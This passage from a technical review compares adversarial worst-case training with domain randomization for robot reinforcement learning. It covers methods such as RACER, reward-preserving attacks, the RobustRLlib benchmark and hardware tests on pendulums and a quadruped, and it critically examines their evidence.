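The best policy isn't known during training, so the program uses a slowly updated copy of the current policy instead. It trains a critic that takes the attack size as an input, then evaluates 40 sizes, each 25% smaller than the one before, and finds the largest that keeps the estimated return above the limit. It draws the actual attack size at random, usually below that maximum, so that the critic also gets data on other sizes.

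This makes the attack strength depend directly on the critic. If an attack would actually leave the agent with 50 but the critic estimates 70, the program allows it even though 50 is below the limit of 68. Schott and colleagues warn that when the policy reaches unfamiliar states, critic errors can make the attacks shrink to nothing or jump to full strength, and the agent may forget what it has learned. They keep training the critic throughout to prevent this.

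Tests of the method on HalfCheetah with false sensor readings used three seeds and 30 million further training steps. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. Agents trained with one fixed attack size did well mainly against attacks of that size. Training with random attack sizes gave broader protection, but the agent trained with α = 0.6 received more reward than the fixed-size and random-size agents at every attack size tested and without an attack.

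All these agents had learned to run before the attacks began, so the experiment doesn't test the period when the critic is least accurate. The attacks also changed only the readings, not the physics.

The rule also limits how cautious the agent becomes. Schott and colleagues show that, roughly, the agent switches to a safer action only if the gain in the worst case is more than α/(1 − α) times the loss in the nominal environment. For α = 0.6 this factor is 1.5, so the agent gives up 10 units of nominal return only if doing so improves the worst case by more than 15. If the strongest attack removes all reward everywhere, safer routes have no worst-case advantage and the best route doesn't change, though the agent may still learn to recover from disturbances along it.

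### Easing off near a fall

Wu and colleagues' RACER algorithm changes the adversary's reward from −r to −(r + R(s)), where R(s) measures how close the robot is to failing. For the simulated walker, R grows as the torso drops below a height of 1.2, leans, or moves faster than a set speed. The adversary loses reward while the robot is in such a state, which encourages it to stop pushing the robot there, or even to push it back towards safety.

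Wu and colleagues compared this rule on Walker-Run with one that encourages attacks in risky states and one that ignores risk. Discouraging attacks in risky states gave the highest returns and the least variation between seeds, while encouraging them made training unstable. With the risk term, the robot also spent more of its training upright and moving.

RACER's other change concerns the two critics in SAC, whose lower estimate goes into the training target. If they estimate 50 and 40, the target uses 40, which is 5 below their average. Wu and colleagues argue that an adversary makes the critics disagree more and so drags the targets down. They add a penalty to the critic's loss:

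λ(q₀ − q₁)² / 4S

where q₀ and q₁ are the two estimates, S is the average size of the estimates, and λ is 0.0001. A tiny constant added to S prevents division by zero.

As written, this penalty is almost certainly too weak to have much effect. If the estimates are 50 and 40 and the target is 45, the ordinary loss pulls each critic towards the target about 900,000 times as strongly as the penalty does. The penalty becomes noticeable only when the values are close to zero. Dividing by S also fails to make the penalty independent of the reward scale, which is what Wu and colleagues intend. If all rewards were ten times as large, the ordinary squared error would grow a hundredfold and the penalty only tenfold.

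The table shows the average return over five seeds when mass, friction and similar properties change. The differences in results between penalty weights look more like variation between seeds than a real effect.

| λ | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 214 | 93 | 233 |
| 0.00001 | 239 | 67 | 232 |
| 0.0001 | 264 | 132 | 241 |
| 0.001 | 205 | 88 | 221 |
| 0.01 | 216 | 122 | 240 |

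On Walker-Run, the standard deviation was around 50 at every penalty weight, about as large as the difference in score between the best setting and no penalty. In all three tasks, the scores also fell at λ = 0.001 and recovered at 0.01, which would be odd if the penalty steadily reduced a harmful disagreement.

RACER as a whole did better than its competitors. Wu and colleagues built it on QARL and tested each finished policy against a new adversary trained to defeat it. RACER scored 300 on Walker-Run and 310 on Cheetah-Run, compared with 254 and 293 for QARL. On Hopper-Stand it scored 190 against QARL's 145, but the standard deviation was about 190 for both methods. On Cartpole both were close to the maximum. The differences consistently favor RACER, which is encouraging, but five seeds are too few to be confident about most of them.

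When Wu and colleagues removed one component at a time, they found that the risk term mainly helped early in training, while the critic penalty seemed to improve stability later. The evidence for the risk term is more convincing because the critic penalty is so small. That evidence fits the explanation that falls produce poor data, which could hold even if the critics were accurate.

### What weakening the adversary costs

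These remedies depend on the critic to different degrees. QARL times increases in the adversary's strength using returns from test episodes, and RACER's risk term uses the robot's height, posture and speed. Errors in the agent's critic don't directly affect QARL's timing or RACER's risk term, although the adversary in both methods learns from its own critic. SoftM2TD3 and reward-preserving attacks use a critic to set how severe training is, so they are more exposed to early errors. SoftM2TD3 reduces this risk by first collecting data from random settings, and reward-preserving attacks have so far avoided it by starting from a trained agent.

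Methods that rely less on the critic require more input from the engineer. QARL needs a minimum return for each task, ranging from 1 for a two-link pendulum to 2,000 for the maze. RACER needs several limits for each robot, such as a minimum torso height, and a limit that suits flat ground could be wrong for a robot that must crouch under an obstacle. The share α in reward-preserving attacks should be easier to choose because it has the same meaning in every task. A good value still depends on how much nominal performance the engineer is willing to lose.

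Weakening the adversary only at the start of training does not necessarily make the final policy less robust. QARL aims to finish with an almost fully rational adversary, so it loses robustness mainly if the schedule stalls. RACER keeps its risk term until training ends, so the agent may get little practice recovering from a second push while already off balance. SoftM2TD3 always leaves some weight on milder settings, which improves average performance but can leave the worst setting with too little training.

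Restricting the adversary throughout training can leave a weakness in the policy that training never reveals. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) trained an adversary to push a quadruped with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, but allowed sideways pushes in only one direction. After training the policy further against these pushes, the researchers let a new adversary push in both sideways directions, and it quickly found and exploited the one missing from the earlier training. An engineer who restricts the adversary during training should therefore test the finished policy by training a new, unrestricted adversary against it.

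## How worst-case training compares with random variation on changed and real systems

Worst-case training is harder than domain randomization, which can also beat a policy trained in a single simulator but needs no adversary or worst-case estimate. The extra difficulty is justified only if the finished policy performs better than one trained with domain randomization when the physics changes or when it runs on a real robot. Few experiments compare the two approaches directly, and their results differ from task to task.

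### What a fair comparison needs

Both methods should get the same amount of simulator experience and similar computing time. Otherwise, one policy may do better only because it trained more. The test conditions should also be new to both policies. If one policy trained with friction between 0.5 and 1.5 and the other only at 1, a test at 0.8 measures how well the first policy learned its training conditions rather than how it handles unfamiliar ones. Each method needs several training runs, because random differences between runs can affect the results more than the choice of method. The final test should be on hardware, which differs from the simulator in some ways that nobody chose.

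Robotics papers seldom meet all these conditions. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* graded one central claim from each of 185 papers. In 145 of them, the comparison isolated the effect of what the researchers transferred, but only 15 of those also reported how much the results varied, and it found no independent replications. The authors picked the papers by hand, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

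### The RobustRLlib benchmark

Chen, Hu and colleagues released RobustRLlib in October 2026 to compare methods that earlier papers had tested on different tasks. It contains 6 standard algorithms and 17 robust ones. The online algorithms learn by acting in a simulator, and the offline ones learn from a fixed set of recorded transitions.

| Group | Robust algorithms | Where the robustness comes from |
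|---|---|---|
| Online, altered simulator | DR-SAC, DR-PPO | Domain randomization |
| Online, altered simulator | RARL-PPO, RARL-TRPO | A trained adversary that pushes the robot |
| Online, altered learning | ATLA, ATLA-SA | A trained adversary that falsifies observations |
| Online, altered learning | RSC-SAC | Invented transitions that break misleading correlations |
| Offline, altered learning | RFQI, RORL, ATLA-IQL | A robust Bellman backup, smoothing, or an observation adversary |
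| Offline, altered data | RSC-IQL, RAMBO, ROMB, FWM, PLR-PVL | Rewritten transitions or futures generated by a learned model |
| Safety-constrained | RAMU, SPiDR | Pessimistic estimates of reward, cost or both |

The library does not include SC-SAC or PPO-PGDLC. Its closest method to the robust Bellman backup is RFQI, which learns offline. The benchmark therefore has no online method that uses the critic's lowest value among nearby states.

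To compare tasks, Chen, Hu and colleagues convert each average return R to a score:

100(R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min)

The two reference returns are fixed for each task. On Hopper they are −20 for a random policy and 3,234 for an expert, so a return of 1,600 scores about 50. Each result in the main tests uses five training seeds and 20 episodes per seed.

Of the benchmark's 273 test configurations, 220 change one property at a time, at four levels of severity. For the simulated walkers and runners, the mildest level multiplies gravity, body dimensions or motor strength by 0.9 or 1.1, and the most severe multiplies them by 0.6 or 1.4. Another 44 configurations apply 22 kinds of disturbance to Hopper, once for online algorithms and once for offline algorithms. The last nine combine several disturbances.

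Across the 220 single changes, both the robust and the standard algorithms did worse as the changes grew. The robust algorithms' lead fell by about half, from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 points at the most severe, where robustness matters most.

These figures can't show whether worst-case training beats random variation, because the library counts domain randomization as a robust method. They also partly reflect how strong the underlying algorithms are. Offline methods that generate futures with a learned model scored 9.8 points above the standard average, but only 2.5 above IQL, the algorithm they are built on.

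Online methods that change the simulator outperformed their base algorithms by 6.6 points (95% interval 3.8 to 9.6), and those that change the learning process did so by 5.5 points (2.8 to 8.3). The intervals overlap, and the first figure combines results from random physics and adversarial pushes.

### Different winners for different errors

The methods differ more clearly across the 22 disturbances on Hopper. DR-SAC, which adds domain randomization to SAC, did best when the dynamics changed and when signals arrived late. The dynamics tests included motors at 80% strength, motors whose strength drifted during the episode, and 60-newton pushes to the torso. ATLA-SA did best when the sensor readings were wrong or something altered the robot's actions.

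The conditions each method trained on don't fully explain where it did best. DR-SAC trained with varied gravity, body dimensions and motor strength, but not with delays. ATLA-SA trained against an adversary that changed only the agent's observations, not its actions. Training with one kind of error can apparently help with another, though all of these tests used a single simulated robot.

DR-SAC trained for 1 million steps and ATLA-SA for about 5 million, because Chen, Hu and colleagues kept the budget from ATLA's original release. This makes DR-SAC's wins impressive and ATLA-SA's harder to interpret, since ATLA-SA also had a network with a memory of the last 100 steps. PPO was given twice as many steps as SAC, but on Walker2d it still took half the computing time (0.8 hours compared with 1.6).

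On the walking and running tasks, DR-SAC had trained with the same properties multiplied by factors from 0.9 to 1.1, so the mildest of the 220 tests were within its training range. Changes of 20% or more were outside that range, so they are a better test of how it performs in unfamiliar conditions.

Robust methods did much worse when disturbances were combined. Chen, Hu and colleagues tested what they considered the strongest online and offline robust methods, ATLA-SA and RORL, on Hopper with altered friction, mass and motor strength, occasional pushes, noisy torques and delayed actions. Both methods fell below half of their nominal scores. Delayed actions alone cut the score by about two-thirds, because a hopping robot that reacts late falls over.

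Both methods also fell below half in a second test, where a simulated arm pushes an object to a target. That test was very harsh, with the mass of the arm's links multiplied by anything from 0.03 to 32. Its ranges came from an earlier system that had trained with domain randomization. Chen, Hu and colleagues didn't include a randomized policy in the combined tests, so the results don't show whether such a policy would have done better.

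The benchmark does compare five PPO-based methods given equal training experience. Each learned to open a drawer with a simulated Franka arm, using three seeds. DR-PPO and SPiDR both succeeded in 99.6% of test episodes. SPiDR kept strain on the arm's joint limits within a budget in 84% of episodes, while DR-PPO did so in none.

That doesn't make domain randomization unsafe, because DR-PPO was trained without such a budget. SPiDR also trains in randomized simulators, but it combines this random variation with pessimism by adding a penalty where the simulators predict different next states.

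### Robust fitted value iteration on real pendulums

Hardware tests of robust fitted value iteration show both a benefit and a cost of worst-case training. Lutter, Mannor and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks*, derived a formula for the algorithm's gradient-based adversary. If the total size of the disturbance can be at most α, the worst disturbance to the state is

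−α∇V / ‖∇V‖

where ∇V is the gradient of the value and ‖∇V‖ is its length. For a gradient of (3, −4) and α = 0.1, the disturbance is (−0.06, 0.08), which lowers the value at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time. The policy follows the same gradient uphill. For the physical parameters, the adversary moves each one to whichever end of a ±15% range is worse.

If the value function is accurate, the formula for the state disturbance becomes exact as the time step approaches zero, because the value then changes linearly with the disturbance. Errors in the value function's slopes would still misdirect both the adversary and the policy. The method also needs the robot's equations of motion and a reward that separates into state and action parts.

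The hardware tests used a cartpole and a Furuta pendulum. The table gives Lutter and colleagues' results for these systems without added weights. They used the version of the algorithm that trains on states from the whole range, because the version that collects states by exploring had failed in simulation. Rewards closer to zero are better. Training episodes for the SAC and PPO policies started with the pendulum at random angles, and "randomized" means that the simulator's parameters also varied.

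| Method | Cartpole success | Cartpole reward | Furuta success | Furuta reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust fitted value iteration | 100% | −74 | 100% | −278 |
| Same method, no adversary | 73% | −144 | 100% | −82 |
| SAC | 53% | −145 | 100% | −351 |
| SAC, randomized | 40% | −296 | 100% | −92 |
| PPO | 0% | −184 | 60% | −755 |
| PPO, randomized | 40% | −144 | 100% | −81 |

On the cartpole, the robust policy performed best. On the Furuta pendulum, it always swung the pendulum up, but its reward was far lower than either randomized policy's.

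All the success rates are multiples of one fifteenth, so they probably come from 15 trials per method. If so, the robust policy's lead over both randomized policies on the cartpole is too large to be luck. Its lead over the same method without an adversary is less certain. That version failed four times and the robust policy never failed, but if the two were equally reliable, all four failures would still occur with the same policy about one time in ten.

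The robust policy behaved differently on the two machines because it reacts strongly to small deviations. On the cartpole, strong actions overcome the cart's static friction. Policies with weaker actions let the pole lean until they pushed hard enough to move the cart, so the cart rocked back and forth. The Furuta pendulum has very little friction, and small delays in its control loop made the robust policy switch rapidly between strong actions in opposite directions. Balancing accounted for about 90% of the robust policy's action cost on the pendulum, compared with 10% for the policy trained without the adversary.

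The training disturbances did not include delay. Lutter and colleagues call worst-case optimization a "double-edged sword" because the stiffness that protects a policy against modelled errors can make it more sensitive to other errors.

They also changed the pendulums' masses by attaching small weights. To imitate a lighter pendulum, they put the weight on the opposite side of the pivot, which moves the centre of mass closer to the pivot. On the Furuta pendulum, the robust policy swung up along nearly the same path every time. The policy trained without the adversary needed several attempts once the added weight reached 3 grams, and the randomized baselines also began to fail as the weight increased. On the cartpole, the robust policy failed slightly more often with added weight because play in the cart's gears kept it from balancing the pole.

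This is the strongest hardware evidence here that worst-case training can beat randomization on changed dynamics, but the adversary may not explain the whole advantage. The value-iteration policies also trained on states from the whole range, which isn't feasible for a walking robot, and the version without an adversary was already about as robust as the randomized baselines.

### Building the uncertainty set from the critic

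A method for larger robots gives the adversary more freedom where the critic is more sensitive. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, define the uncertainty set over the parameters of the transition model. The set is an ellipsoid whose shape changes with the state and action:

1. Predict the next state from the model's nominal parameters.
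2. Use the critic to estimate the value of that state.
3. Find g, the slope of the value with respect to each parameter.
4. Divide g by its length to get d.
5. Allow every parameter change αw for which Σ(wᵢ/dᵢ)² ≤ 1.

Suppose the slopes for two parameters are 4 and 3. The slope vector has length 5, so d is (0.8, 0.6), and the adversary can change the first parameter by up to 0.8α and the second by up to 0.6α. If the value is linear, the worst combination within this ellipse lowers it by about 3.7α, compared with 5α for a circle of radius α. The ellipse is therefore milder for the same α, but it allows larger changes to the more sensitive parameter than to the other.

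In tests with SAC, the method models each transition as a Gaussian centred on the recorded next state, without using physical parameters such as mass. The adversary therefore in effect moves that state, much as in SC-SAC. Errors in the critic also affect the uncertainty set. If the critic wrongly estimates a slope of zero in some direction, the set allows no change in that direction, and the policy isn't protected against such changes.

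Zhang, Wang and Boedecker trained policies on six simulated tasks, each with one fixed set of physical parameters and five seeds. They then tested the policies while varying four parameters per task, one at a time. For each of 20 values of a parameter, they ran 100 episodes and took the tenth percentile of the returns. They averaged these percentiles over the parameter's range. The tenth percentile suits the goal of robustness better than an average would because it measures how the policy does in its worse episodes.

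The improvements were large for some parameters. When friction varied in a quadruped walking task, the method scored 970 and ordinary SAC scored 684. But when joint damping varied in a task where a two-legged robot has to stand, the method scored 515, below SAC's 607. The method ranked first on average in four of the six tasks, and a simple penalty on the critic's weights ranked higher in the other two. Each critic update took about 50% longer than in ordinary SAC.

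When all four parameters changed together, the method's advantage over SAC shrank to 2% on swinging up a cartpole, 5% on standing and 2% on quadruped walking. The benchmark also had no domain randomization baseline, so its results show only that the method can outperform training in a single simulator.

Zhang, Wang and Boedecker compared worst-case training with domain randomization on a real Unitree A1 quadruped, running 50 trials of about 30 seconds for each method. In the standing task, the robot failed to stand with ordinary SAC, while the worst-case policy did as well as in simulation and could replace domain randomization. In the walking task, the robot hardly moved its legs with ordinary SAC. With the worst-case policy, it moved all four legs but did much worse than in simulation, and the policy trained with domain randomization did better.

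Randomization used more information about the real robot. Its simulators had masses from 10 to 14 kg and sensor delays from 0 to 40 milliseconds, the same ranges that Zhang, Wang and Boedecker list for the real robot, while the worst-case policy trained with a mass of 12 kg and no delay. Training with the expected errors seems to have helped more in walking, where velocity estimates were noisy and late. However, randomization was slower to train and required the researchers to choose the ranges. The policy couldn't learn even in simulation when they varied the motor controllers' gains too widely, and it didn't transfer when they varied them too little.

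### What simulation and hardware can each show

Simulated tests are good for finding the cause of a failure. Researchers can change one property at a time, try values that would break a real robot, and repeat each condition thousands of times. But the tests include only the errors that somebody programmed. The robust policy chattered on the real Furuta pendulum, although nothing in the simulation indicated that it would. Its action cost in simulation was slightly lower than that of the policy without an adversary (4.8 compared with 5.9).

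A hardware trial includes every real error at once, so when the worst-case policy walked poorly on the A1, the trial couldn't show how much delay, sensor noise and motor strength each contributed. Fifty trials on one robot are also weak evidence of how the policy would perform on another robot with different wear. Repeated trials of a single trained policy don't show how the result would change with another training seed.

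Attaching weights to a real pendulum changes one property while leaving all the other real errors in place, so it combines some of the strengths of both kinds of test. The Go2 payload tests did this with a walking robot, but they compared worst-case training only with ordinary PPO, so they don't help choose between worst-case training and randomization.

Researchers can also use measurements from the real machine to check whether simulated tests are severe enough. Chen, Hu and colleagues found an execution delay of 83 milliseconds and command noise of 0.020 radian in a two-armed robot's hardware logs. Both matched the second of their four simulated levels, so the tests included worse conditions than the robot had met.

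### When worst-case training makes sense

Worst-case training is easiest to justify when failures are rare but severe. Suppose one simulator in a thousand makes a robot fall, which lowers its return by 100. Preventing that fall raises the average return by only 0.1, so domain randomization only weakly favors policies that prevent it. An engineer could make randomized training more cautious by penalizing falls more heavily. With a penalty of 10,000, preventing the fall would add about 10 to the average. This works only if the dangerous condition appears in training often enough for the policy to learn from it.

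Worst-case training can also help with errors that nobody thought to randomize, as in SC-SAC's tests with changed mass and friction. It is also useful when engineers can't change the simulator, for example because it is commercial software that hides its physics. But the Furuta pendulum example shows that an adversary that applies several kinds of disturbance can still miss the one that matters.

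Random variation is simpler than worst-case training, and its critic targets contain no minimum over uncertain estimates. It also has a longer record on hardware. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* reports that a robot hand learned to manipulate a physical Rubik's Cube by training with randomization ranges that widened as the policy improved. A Digit humanoid walked outdoors after training in randomized simulators with a network that could infer current conditions from recent experience. Most of these systems combined randomization with other techniques, so they don't show how much randomization contributed by itself.

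Adding more kinds of variation can help too. In real-robot manipulation tests, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that varying the background, lighting, distracting objects, table height and camera position together gave the highest success rate. These variations change what the robot sees and where things are, so they don't test changes in mass or friction.

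Theory gives limited help in choosing between worst-case training and domain randomization. An exact worst-case value provides a lower bound, but a neural critic's estimate doesn't, because it may be too high. For domain randomization, *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that the known bounds on the loss from simulation to reality assume at least a finite number of actions. Most robot controllers choose from a continuous range.

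The two approaches can also be combined. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker suggest that a worst-case penalty could allow narrower randomization ranges without making the policy less robust. An engineer could then randomize the errors that measurements reveal, such as delay, and use a small uncertainty set for the rest. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this combination on the A1.
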